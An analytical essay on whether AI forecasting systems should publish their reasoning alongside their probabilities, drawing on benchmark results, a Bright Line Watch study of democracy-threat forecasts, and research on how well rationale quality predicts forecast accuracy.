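# Should AI forecasting systems publish their reasoning alongside their predictions?

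## What an AI forecast is and what could be published with it

An AI forecasting system is a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed research procedure, that gives probabilities for future events. A user might ask whether a party will win an election or when a company will go public. The answer is a number or a range, and many systems attach a written explanation, which forecasters call a rationale. Startups including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic build such systems, and some of their forecasts are public.

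The best of these systems now roughly match "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people who forecast world events unusually well. Readers therefore have some reason to believe a system's probability even if they could never repeat the research behind it, and the publisher has to decide what else to show them. A rationale could help readers find mistakes. It could also lead them to trust the forecast more than they should, help interested parties learn which facts to manipulate, or push markets and governments towards the predicted outcome. Publishing a probability alone can do some of the same harm, so evidence about the effects of publishing a number does not settle whether to publish the reasons.

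### From a question to a probability

Forecasting starts with wording the question, since nobody can score a forecast unless the question defines in advance what counts as a yes. FutureSearch's technical guide for users, *Forecast*, is one source of advice on this. The company tells anyone asking about a prediction market to copy the market's rules word for word, because clauses that look like boilerplate often decide the outcome.

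Next, the system researches the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, describes how a system from the company Cassi AI does this. It generates sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves material and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then produce forecasts, and another language model analyses their reasoning and produces a final forecast. Combining several forecasts into one is called aggregation, and simpler systems take the median. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that also runs tournaments for AI systems ("bots"), surveyed bot makers after its autumn 2025 season. Of the winners, 86% aggregated several forecasts. Winning bots also called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for the other bots.

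Many systems then adjust the probability with a formula. A common method, Platt scaling, converts the probability to log-odds, multiplies it by one constant and adds another, with both constants fitted to the system's past results. If the multiplier is 1.5 and the added constant is zero, a raw 70% becomes 78%. Some systems also cap their answers, because one confident mistake can cancel a season's gains in score. FutureSearch keeps its yes-or-no probabilities between 3% and 97%, so its 3% could mean one chance in thirty or one in a million. A reader who doesn't know about the cap will misread the number, even if the published rationale is good.

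In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system was running three subagents and had read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7%, with four reasons and 212 sources.

The first reason was that more than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work has failed. The second was that the project's own roadmap puts products on the market in five to seven years or more, which leaves little time for late trials, approval and mass use by 2040, on a budget under $500 million. The third was that people may not bother to use nasal sprays regularly for a mild illness, while cleaning indoor air is expensive and the evidence for it is mixed. The last was that the United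 States does not routinely count colds, and behaviour during the pandemic distorted the baseline, so even a real halving might be hard to demonstrate.

Preseen's system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording. Numbers this close are only mildly reassuring, since all three forecasters may have relied on the same public facts.

The fourth reason concerns measurement, so some of the remaining 93% covers futures in which colds do halve but nobody can prove it. A donor who cares about colds rather than how the question resolves should therefore want a somewhat higher figure, and could not have learned that from the 7% alone. But FutureSearch gives no probability for any of the requirements it says must all be met, so a reader who disputes one cannot tell how far the forecast should move. Four requirements at 51% each would give about 7%,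 while four at 60% each would give about 13%. FutureSearch also calls a halving an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", which leaves unclear whether the 7% allows for such acceleration.

### How accurate the systems are

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. FutureSearch's forecast of a 7% chance that colds will have halved by 2040 will score 0.07² = 0.0049 if they have not and (0.07 − 1)² = 0.8649 if they have.

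Preseen's 8.8% would score 0.0077 or 0.8317, depending on the outcome, so we will learn almost nothing from the result in 2040 about which company had the better forecast. If the true chance were exactly 7%, Preseen's expected score would be only about 0.0003 worse than a 7% forecast's, and detecting that difference would take an enormous number of similar questions. For rare and distant events, scores arrive late and do little to show which forecaster was better, and until they arrive readers can examine only the reasons.

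Scores are plentiful for questions that resolve sooner. One fast way to get them is "pastcasting", which Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes in its report on a benchmark that FutureSearch built. In the benchmark, AI agents forecast 1,907 questions whose answers are already known, while searching a frozen snapshot of the internet that does not contain those answers. Comparisons with people mostly use events that have not happened yet.

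The best known of these is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which draws its questions from prediction markets and from economic and other data series. In July 2026 the institute found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, Cassi's, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often concern novel, one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, on different questions, so it compares the two using a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable over time.

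In his *Financial Times* column *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tim Harford (2026) explains that on the benchmark's scale, an infallible forecaster would score 100 and someone who called everything 50-50 would score 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster could earn 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that then happened and 31.1% to every event that did not. Each of those forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.097, well above the perfect score of 0.

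Metaculus has a more direct comparison, because its hired professionals and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the lead was 20.03 points. A team of all 274 bots, however, trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

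AI systems are weak at two kinds of forecast that matter for policy, conditional forecasts and forecasts about AI itself. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a stated action is taken or a stated event occurs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted in November thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. As for forecasts about AI, it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026, though that summer the best human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening that year at 5%.

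### The layers of disclosure

A publisher can release much more than the number, and can release some parts without the others. The table shows what each part would contain for the colds forecast, and whether FutureSearch includes it when a user publishes a forecast.

| Layer | For the colds forecast | On FutureSearch's public pages |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 7% | Yes |
| Source list | The 212 sources | Yes, every source the agents read |
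| Assumptions | What "halved" means; whether rapid AI progress counts | In part: the question appears, the user's own data does not |
| Rationale | The four reasons | Yes, in full |
| Reasoning trace | The working text that the models produced before answering | No |
| Method | Models, prompts, aggregation, later adjustments | In part, in separate documentation |

The layers support different checks. With the source list, a reader could look up the 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light that FutureSearch's system cited and see whether it really found no significant drop in infections. The list would not show whether the trial affected the forecast. The rationale addresses that, but a model writes it for readers, and it may differ from the reasoning trace. Both texts may also differ from the process that produced the forecast, and the more forecasts a system merges, the harder it is to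 tell which reasons the final number reflects.

FutureSearch promises to publish more than the other companies discussed here. Its *Published forecasts* says that the company publishes the answer, the full rationale and every source, and removes only the input data of the person who ran the forecast. Further down, the page adds that the company also removes internal fields, including "trace mappings and analysis metadata". The input can change a forecast greatly. In FutureSearch's example, a firm wants to know how many subscribers it would have in a year if it held its price. With no facts about the firm, the system gave a range of 660 to 22,000. Two sentences of context narrowed it to between 1,900 and 2,480. An outsider who read the rationale without those two sentences could follow the argument but couldn't check the facts it started from.

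Assumptions deserve more attention than they usually get, especially in forecasts about decisions. Unless the user specifies otherwise, FutureSearch's system assumes that the decision comes soon, that other people react to it realistically, and that all later consequences count. A user who supplies a different assumption replaces all three defaults, so two forecasts about the same decision can rest on very different assumptions.

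A published forecast also affects other forecasts, because FutureSearch adds each one to a shared "world model", a store of the factors behind its past forecasts that the system uses to keep related answers consistent. The public page shows how many related questions the system weighed the answer against. This number is useful because two FutureSearch forecasts that agree are not independent confirmation of each other.

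The other companies publish less consistently. Preseen has public web pages for individual questions. Robert de Neufville, who works with the company, points readers to several of them in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), including one on whether the NASDAQ will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030. Mantic posts forecasts on its blog and has described part of its method, including an experimental combination of four models, one of which it trained further for forecasting.

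Metaculus mostly publishes information about bots' accuracy and methods. Its *FutureEval* gives major models the same fixed prompt and ranks them, and it also runs the bot tournaments alongside forecasts from professionals. Metaculus also publishes research on what bot makers build and which search tools they use, and a few makers have released their code. Outsiders can learn a good deal from this about why some bots beat others, but much less about why a bot made a particular forecast.

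### Who wants the reasons

In 2024, FutureSearch described a "rationale-shaped hole" in forecasting. It argued that good forecasters produce facts, reasons and models that are often worth more than the final probability, and that the field throws most of this away. The company blamed incentives. A tournament needs thirty to fifty questions to tell skill from luck, so competitors gain more by spending a spare hour getting another question roughly right than by writing an explanation, which earns no points. Even prominent commissioned forecasts had this problem. A panel of 50 superforecasters on the origins of Covid-19 reported using base rates and scientific evidence, but the published account did not include them.

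FutureSearch rated models above prose because a reader can change a number in a model and see the effect on the conclusion. Its own explanation of the colds forecast falls short of that standard because it has no numbers for the individual steps.

Other forecasters replied that probabilities are useful even without published reasoning. People rely on weather forecasts without studying the meteorology because the forecasts have a long public record. A series of probabilities also shows when opinion shifts, and comparing two people's probabilities shows which disagreements are worth arguing about. One critic worried that AI-written rationales could backfire with officials, who would complain that it is all hallucination instead of complaining that forecasters make up numbers. FutureSearch answered that senior people tend to look only briefly at the accuracy record before asking how they are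 supposed to use the number.

A further argument for publishing reasons, which came from inside the company, is that nobody can tell how to combine two forecasts without knowing what each forecaster relied on. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each arrives at 70%. Together, their evidence supports about 84% if it is entirely separate, but still 70% if both read the same report.

The weather reply holds for weather, where forecasts resolve daily, but it is much weaker for colds in 2040, which no track record covers. De Neufville argues that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. That seems correct, though de Neufville's company and FutureSearch both sell detailed answers and so have a commercial interest in the conclusion. A persuasive but mistaken rationale would also go uncorrected longest on questions with no track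 record.

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket publish a price, which traders read as a probability, without an official account of the reasons behind it. No single person could write one, because the price results from many trades made for different reasons, and traders with private information have a financial motive to keep it to themselves. The argument for relying on the price alone is that traders who are wrong lose money and that manipulating a busy market is expensive. Crowd forecasting platforms are similar. Metaculus publishes a community probability alongside users' comments, which it has used AI to summarise, but no user has to explain the combined probability.

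Alexander expects people to accept an 11% chance from an AI that they would mock as false precision from a person. He was less accepting himself when the systems estimated the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch put it at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. Alexander's own movement had been putting its money and energy into such a treaty. He set the figures aside because the question, he said, was outside what these systems are probably good at, and he conceded that this looked bad for someone predicting that others would be too stubborn to trust them.

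Harford raises a different doubt, about whether people should hand forecasting to machines at all. Someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that drafting requires, and Harford thinks the same is true of forecasting. Scenario planning is useful partly because it makes experts and decision makers think about the unexpected together. Tetlock, with Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Harford concludes that forecasting in good faith makes people better, and that they should think carefully before giving the job entirely to machines. Publishing a rationale only partly answers this concern, because reading someone else's reasoning is different from working through a question oneself. Harford also observes that experts and language models are both good at producing plausible justifications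 for what they say, and values testable predictions because they expose this. On that view, publishing only a rationale would be worse than publishing only a numerical forecast that can be scored.

Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, whose book *Prophecy* is about prediction and power, as saying that to be certain where a person will be tomorrow, you have to force them to be there. He adds that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies would control the most accurate ones.

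A forecast can affect events without anyone intending it. If donors see the 7% forecast and keep their money, the colds project becomes more likely to fail, and the forecast is self-fulfilling. If the stated reason, that $500 million is probably far too little, prompts them to give more, the forecast is self-defeating.

Publishing reasons also makes it easier to game a forecast, which means changing it by altering what the forecaster observes rather than the underlying facts. Once the project's managers know that the system relied on their roadmap, they could publish a more optimistic one without changing the trials.

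By contrast, a forecast can anchor readers even if only the number is published. A reader who sees 7% before making an estimate will tend to stay too close to it. Something similar can happen inside AI forecasting systems, so FutureSearch warns its users never to paste in figures from an earlier forecast, because "they come back as a premise".

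## Published rationales for forecasts of democratic erosion

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) describes how specialists compared AI forecasts with human ones, read the AI systems' rationales and acted on some of what they found. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists that has surveyed experts about the state of American democracy since 2017. In December 2025 it launched the US Democracy Threat Index, a set of 39 questions on Metaculus about events that would damage democratic norms, such as a president suspending habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court). Forecasters answer each question for both 2025–2026 and 2027–2028, and the most accurate share $10,000 in prizes. Metaculus combines their answers into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

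In July 2026 the group asked 568 political scientists six of the questions, with the exact rules for what would count as a yes. It then adjusted the median answers, because in earlier years the experts had predicted more bad events than occurred. The much larger comparison between the crowd and the AI systems covered the 26 questions about 2025–2026 that were still open when the systems made their forecasts, and 38 about 2027–2028.

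*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a searchable web page from Bright Line Watch, publishes the rationales for AI forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Mantic's forecasts are from 16 June, Preseen's from 8 and 21 July, and FutureSearch's from 7 to 27 July. The political scientists had until 27 July to respond, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. Some disagreements could therefore reflect only news that arrived during those eight weeks. The political scientists gave no reasons for their forecasts because the survey was already long.

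### Facts that changed the record

The largest disagreement was about whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or accept a civilian executive position in 2025–2026. The crowd gave this 7% and Mantic 24%, but Preseen gave it 100% and FutureSearch 99%. Preseen and FutureSearch had found that it had already happened. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral and head of the Navy Reserve, had filed on 20 January to run for the House of Representatives, less than six months after leaving active duty. This counted under the question's rules, and Metaculus resolved the question as Yes.

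Lacore's candidacy had been public for more than five months. At one point before it resolved, the Metaculus question *Will an active duty U.S. senior military leader join an election campaign* had 87 forecasters and no comments. The title may have misled people, since Lacore was no longer on active duty. The tournament also gave forecasters no reason to share what they found, because anyone who spotted the candidacy could gain points by raising their own forecast to 99% without telling competitors. One such forecaster among 87 would barely move the median, so somebody may have known about the candidacy even though the crowd's forecast was 7%.

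A second correction concerned whether a cabinet agency would give a company a benefit worth $100 million after a connected payment of $1 million to an organisation or cryptocurrency tied to the president. The crowd gave 13%, Mantic 31%, FutureSearch 92% and Preseen 97%. FutureSearch cited a contract that the Department of Homeland Security had awarded without competition to GEO Group, which had given $1 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund linked to President Trump. FutureSearch and Preseen also cited other contracts that might qualify. Metaculus resolved this question as Yes too.

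Seven of the index's questions about 2025–2026 resolved as Yes between its launch and August. Five were the ones the crowd had thought most likely. The crowd had thought the other two, Lacore and GEO Group, unlikely, and AI forecasters supplied the evidence for both. The index is the average probability across its questions, so correcting these two from 7% and 13% to 100% raises the 2025–2026 figure by nearly five percentage points. For comparison, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, Alexander treated an eight-point fall in the 2027–2028 index as a real change in the outlook that needed explaining.

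The rationales also exposed a badly written question about whether the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission would approve a merger worth at least $5 billion after a related $1 million expenditure of the same kind. Preseen and FutureSearch cited past deals that seemed to qualify, including Capital One's purchase of Discover. After considering those cases, Metaculus concluded that the criteria misstated what the agencies do and that applying them would require nonpublic information about when the agencies got involved. American antitrust agencies generally decide whether to challenge a merger and do not formally approve it. Metaculus annulled the question, *Will DOJ or FTC approve a $5bn merger or acquisition*, which had listed 102 forecasters.

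### Evidence that fell short

In four other cases, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave a high probability on the grounds that existing evidence might already satisfy the criteria. Bright Line Watch reviewed the evidence and judged it too weak to recommend a resolution. The table lists these cases alongside the two successful corrections.

| Event in 2025–2026 | Crowd | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Result of the check |
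|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian executive post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Resolved Yes |
| Firm gets a $100m benefit after a $1m expenditure | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Resolved Yes |
| A state loses its anti-SLAPP law | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Evidence insufficient |
| Justice Department announces a case against a high-profile opponent | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Evidence insufficient |
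| Administration alters or delays a major economic indicator | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Evidence insufficient |
| Executive official orders police not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Evidence insufficient |

Anti-SLAPP laws protect people from lawsuits meant to punish them for speaking out, usually by letting a court dismiss such a suit early. Metaculus had recorded that no state lost its law in 2021–2022 or 2023–2024, which makes the crowd's 3% forecast easy to understand. But the question's wording, which requires that a state "no longer have a previously existing" law, is not entirely clear. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Washington State's supreme court struck down its law in 2015, and the state passed a new one in 2021. The court's decision would clearly have counted as a loss. If a state instead replaced its law with a stronger one on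 the same day, a literal reader might also count that as a loss, though most people would not.

The other criteria are also open to interpretation. For the Justice Department question, an opponent must be a current or former president or vice president, a top congressional leader, or someone who managed an earlier impeachment of the sitting president, so the prosecutions of James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general, don't qualify. On economic data, the rationales differed on whether a delay caused by a government shutdown counts.

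Bright Line Watch describes seven disputes of this kind, including the merger question, and three of them changed the record. Those changes were worth the small effort of reading some web pages, but anyone who had simply trusted the more confident AI forecast would have gone wrong in most of the cases. The four rejected claims are not yet failed forecasts, because the events could still happen before the end of the year. If no state loses its anti-SLAPP law, Preseen's 98% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.96, against 0.0009 for the crowd, which would more than cancel the advantage Preseen gained by finding Lacore.

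### Why the forecasts agreed more about 2027–2028

The correlation between the crowd's forecasts and the median AI forecast was 0.30 for 2025–2026 and 0.88 for 2027–2028, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Bright Line Watch attributes the difference to disagreement about whether past events meet the criteria, which can't affect the 2027–2028 forecasts because nothing in that period has happened yet. The 2025–2026 forecasts combined predictions about future events with judgments about past ones.

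This explanation is probably right, but the 0.88 correlation overstates the contrast. The 2027–2028 set includes events that had already occurred in 2025–2026, such as mass pardons for the president's associates. All forecasters rated these as very likely to happen again, which raises the correlation. Without them it is 0.65, which is the better comparison because the 2025–2026 set also leaves out events that had already resolved. With only 26 questions, a few extreme ones can also change the correlation substantially. The median AI forecast was 99% on the military question, 92% on the $100 million benefit and 61% on the anti-SLAPP question, against 7%, 13% and 3% from the crowd. Recalculating the 0.30 correlation without those three questions would be a simple test of the explanation.

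Some disagreements were clearly about the future. The crowd gave a 33% chance that the president's net worth would reach four times its pre-presidency value by the end of 2026, while the AI systems gave 5% to 9%. For 2027–2028, the crowd gave 66% and the systems 14% to 31%. No overlooked document will settle these disagreements, but rationales can still show which past events a forecaster relied on. For example, a forecaster estimating how often the government will investigate its opponents could start from the whole period since Watergate or only from 2025 and 2026, and would get very different answers. Readers who know which period the forecaster chose can object to the choice, even if nobody can prove it wrong.

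The rationales also revealed a mistake in reasoning. Bright Line Watch asked the experts, Preseen and FutureSearch to assume that each of the six events had occurred, and then to estimate how it would turn out. One rationale shows that FutureSearch's system didn't make this assumption. The mistake is hard to detect from a number alone, because the wrong answer can look reasonable. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of being attempted and, if attempted, a 50% chance of succeeding. A forecaster who forgets the assumption will answer 10% instead of 50%. Bright Line Watch multiplies this answer by the 20% chance of an attempt to get the overall risk, so it would calculate 2% instead of the correct 10%. The group suspects that some of its human experts made the same mistake, but it can't tell which ones because they didn't explain their answers.

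### Whether the numbers would have been enough

A sensible forecaster gives an open question a probability of 100% only after concluding that the event has happened, so the number is a strong hint even without a rationale. With two systems near 100% and the crowd at 7%, a specialist would probably have investigated, and would have found Lacore fairly quickly by searching for recently retired admirals and generals running for office. In that case, the rationale may have done little more than save some time.

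The GEO Group example is a stronger argument for publishing reasons. A reader who saw only the probabilities, 92% and 97%, would have had to match large federal contracts against political donations without knowing which agency or firm to look at. The merger question is a stronger example still, because people discovered its flaw when they tried to apply the criteria to actual deals. They might have looked for such deals after seeing a high probability, but they could not have learned from it that the criteria were unworkable.

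The probabilities also didn't help separate good leads from bad ones. The evidence held up for the $100 million benefit but not for the loss of an anti-SLAPP law, yet Preseen gave them 97% and 98%. On the question about court orders, the median AI forecast was 14%, close to the crowd's 19%, so a publisher who released only the median would have hidden Preseen's 67% and the claim behind it.

None of this required a long explanation. "Nancy Lacore filed on 20 January" would have been enough to correct the military question. Preseen's rationales averaged 1,513 words, FutureSearch's 404 and Mantic's 220. At those lengths, the rationales for the 38 questions about 2027–2028 alone total about 81,000 words, the length of a novel, and few readers will finish them. If the systems had published only the two or three most important facts, with links, readers might have caught the same factual errors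 with much less effort. They would have been less likely to catch FutureSearch's conditioning mistake, which was a flaw in the argument.

It may not be necessary to publish anything. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a FutureSearch system that writes forecasting questions and resolves them automatically. Metaculus could run a similar system over its open questions every week and send any apparent resolutions to its staff, who would still need to see the evidence, though the public would not. This could help human resolvers. Metaculus mistakenly resolved another question in the index, about military deployments in American cities, as Yes, then annulled and relaunched it.

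We can't tell from this exercise how much the reasons added, because nobody randomly assigned readers to see them. A proper test would give some checkers only the probabilities, others the probabilities with a list of sources, and others the full rationales. It would then compare how many errors each group found, how long they took and how many bad corrections they accepted. The checkers here were also unusually well placed, because Bright Line Watch chose the questions, knew the criteria and could raise problems directly with Metaculus. A hiring experiment discussed later is a better guide to how ordinary readers respond to an AI's reasoning. Finally, the disputes came to light because forecasters disagreed. If the crowd and all three systems had missed the same candidacy, their forecasts would have matched and the checkers would have had much less reason to look.

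### After the midterms

By August, 11 of the 37 events the index was then tracking for 2025–2026 had occurred, four of them before the index existed. Bright Line Watch last checked the questions' status on 19 August. Most of the other questions will stay open until 31 December even if nothing happens, because Metaculus resolves a question as No before the period ends only if the event has become impossible.

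The November elections bear most directly on the question of whether two or more losing major-party candidates for governor or senator in competitive races would refuse to concede. The experts' adjusted forecast was 14% and the crowd's 17%, while Preseen gave 26%, FutureSearch 37% and Mantic 42%. Early reports conflicted. The day after the vote, Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026) quoted *Wired* as finding that election deniers appeared to be accepting defeat. Eight days later, Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quoted the *New York Times* as suggesting that refusals to concede were more common than ever.

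The Alaska Senate race shows how much a question's outcome can depend on its resolution rules. Rivas reported in *Sen. Dan Sullivan campaign says it won’t concede Alaska Senate race* (2026) that on 16 November the Republican incumbent's campaign said he would not concede before the state certified the result. Hanson reported in *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes* (2026) that Sullivan conceded the day after certification, while pointing to federal and state investigations that were still open. Someone checking on 17 November, when the Associated Press called the race for his opponent, might have counted him as refusing to concede, but someone checking at the end of the month would not. The question requires two such candidates, so Sullivan could not have settled it alone, but his concession makes a No more likely. A No would favour the crowd over all three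 AI systems, although a single question is weak evidence about who forecasts better.

Forecasters also disagree about how Bright Line Watch's experts will rate American democracy at the end of 2026. The Metaculus crowd expected a rating of 51 out of 100, which would be the lowest in the survey's history, while Mantic and FutureSearch both expected 56. The experts gave it 60 in July, and they can read all of these forecasts before they rate it again.

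## Whether better rationales mean better forecasts in the Good Judgment Project

Bright Line Watch's specialists could check details in the rationales, such as Nancy Lacore's candidacy, against public records. Most readers will instead judge how careful the explanation sounds and trust the probability accordingly. That is sensible only if careful-sounding explanations tend to come with accurate forecasts.

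Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested whether better rationales mean better forecasts using data from the Good Judgment Project. This project, Tetlock's team, won a geopolitical forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its forecasters left 424,764 rationales, many of them worthless. The stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 pairs of forecasts and rationales. Half of these rationales were no longer than 35 words.

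### How a model scored the rationales

The researchers defined sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted how most of them would relate to accuracy. They expected better forecasts to accompany "Statistical Reasoning", which means using past cases or data, for example to work out how often similar events have happened. They expected worse forecasts to accompany "Simplification Bias", which means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored every rationale on each pattern, giving 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence and 2 for clear evidence. The scoring cost about $400 in total.

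A regression then combined the pattern scores into one number, weighting each pattern by how well it predicted accuracy and dropping patterns that added nothing. The researchers measured a single forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the previous eleven forecasters on the same question, so nobody gained by choosing easy questions. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by averaging the forecaster's performance over a season.

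The combined score correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters. If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, which is only roughly true, then of two forecasts picked at random, the one with the higher-scoring rationale would be more accurate about 56% of the time. Of two forecasters picked at random, the one with the higher score would be more accurate about 67% of the time.

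Luck explains much of the difference. A well-judged forecast of 10% looks bad one time in ten, and only averaging over many questions removes that noise. No other indicator the researchers tried, including the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season, predicted the accuracy of single forecasts better than the rationale score. But past accuracy was clearly better at predicting how well a person would do over a whole season, with a correlation of .70 against .55 for the rationale score. The score is therefore most useful where no track record exists, as with colds in 2040. However, the tournament's questions stayed open for weeks or months, and nobody knows whether the same patterns matter for forecasts over decades.

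The score was also much better at finding bad forecasts than good ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. In the lowest group, the average Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and in the third-lowest it was only 0.04 worse. Accuracy rose by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Readers can reasonably treat a poor rationale as a warning, but an excellent one gives them little extra reason to trust the forecast.

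These results don't isolate the value of the rationale, because GPT-4o also saw the probability. The pattern with the largest positive weight was a match between the two, which readers can check only if the publisher releases both.

### What human readers rewarded

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale, using the project's checklist for good reasoning. These raters knew the questions well because they had already forecast on them. Across 5,190 rationales, their average ratings correlated with accuracy at only .07, compared with .23 for the model's scores on the same rationales. In the betting example, these correlations correspond to success rates of about 52% and 57%.

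The raters rewarded rationales that relied on facts, but they rewarded length almost as much. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at .62 with its rating but at −.03 with the forecast's accuracy. People who generally wrote more were somewhat better forecasters, but a long rationale was no sign that the particular forecast was good. Raters gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest predictor of inaccuracy in the researchers' regression. They also didn't agree much with one another, with an average correlation of .33 between two raters.

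The comparison was somewhat unfair to the raters, because the researchers had fitted the model's score to predict accuracy, while the raters were judging usefulness and could not see the probability. A rationale can be useful even if its author's forecast is poor, because it may contain a fact that others missed.

A second dataset gave a less clear result. It came from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment with 24 questions that resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The outcomes therefore could not have been in that data, as those of events from 2011 to 2015 might have been. Karvetski and colleagues kept the weights from the old tournament, and the scores still predicted accuracy, but this time human ratings were slightly better at predicting the accuracy of single forecasts.

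| Correlation with accuracy | Model's score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | .23 | .07 |
| Tournament, forecasters | .50 | .40 |
| 2025 experiment, single forecasts | .16 | .19 |
| 2025 experiment, forecasters | .46 | .33 |

Raters in the experiment judged how much a rationale helped them update their own forecasts, which may be a better test than whether it follows a checklist. But the participants, the questions and the form of the forecasts also differed, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement. Length had the strongest correlation with the helpfulness ratings, at .53.

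### Whether this carries over to AI rationales

Both datasets contain only human forecasts, and there is good reason to expect the method to work less well on AI text. Its power came mostly from identifying weak rationales, such as those that relied on gut feeling or considered only one side, and AI systems rarely write like that. If nearly all AI rationales fall into the upper groups, the score can't do much to separate them.

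Developers could also tailor rationales to the scorer. The sixty definitions are public, so a developer could tell a system to mention base rates and avoid sounding certain. Looking up a base rate usually helps a person make a better forecast, but a model can mention one without using it. AI graders may also be easy to sway. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that AI-written arguments changed how plausible people and models found answers to commonsense questions, and that the models were more sensitive to them.

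The available tests on AI text are indirect. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to rate the reasoning of five models on criteria such as the choice of sources and how well the prediction followed from the argument. GPT-5 scored highest, with 3.88 out of 5, and Llama 4 Scout lowest, with 2.68. Human raters differed from the judge by less than half a point on average, but the top four models were also within half a point of one another. Agreement with human raters is also weak reassurance if those raters reward length. Finally, a ranking of models does not show whether one model's better-rated rationales accompany its better forecasts, which is what the reader of a single forecast needs to know.

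In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date and, separately, how someone might achieve them. Between GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4, the proposals improved from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10 for specificity, but only from 2.2 to 3.3 for resemblance to the method that actually worked. GPT-5.4 was no better at forecasting whether an advance would happen, with 49% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions against 52% for GPT-4o, both about what guessing would achieve. It was better at predicting dates and at picking the successful approach from a list of four (79% against 53%). However, the proposals were not rationales for the yes-or-no forecasts, and the models did better when they received earlier research, as forecasting systems normally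 do.

The length of an explanation is no more reliable a sign of accuracy for models than for people. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared the reasoning traces of ten models on mathematics and science problems and found that shorter traces for the same question were more often correct.

### What full reasoning traces added

FutureSearch has examined AI reasoning more directly with BTF-2, the predecessor of the BTF-3 benchmark. BTF-2 contains 1,417 questions about late 2025 and records every search, page read and intermediate thought. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues used it to compare an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 with a stronger system that FutureSearch built by combining and correcting several forecasts. The stronger system's Brier score was 0.119, and the agent's was 0.130.

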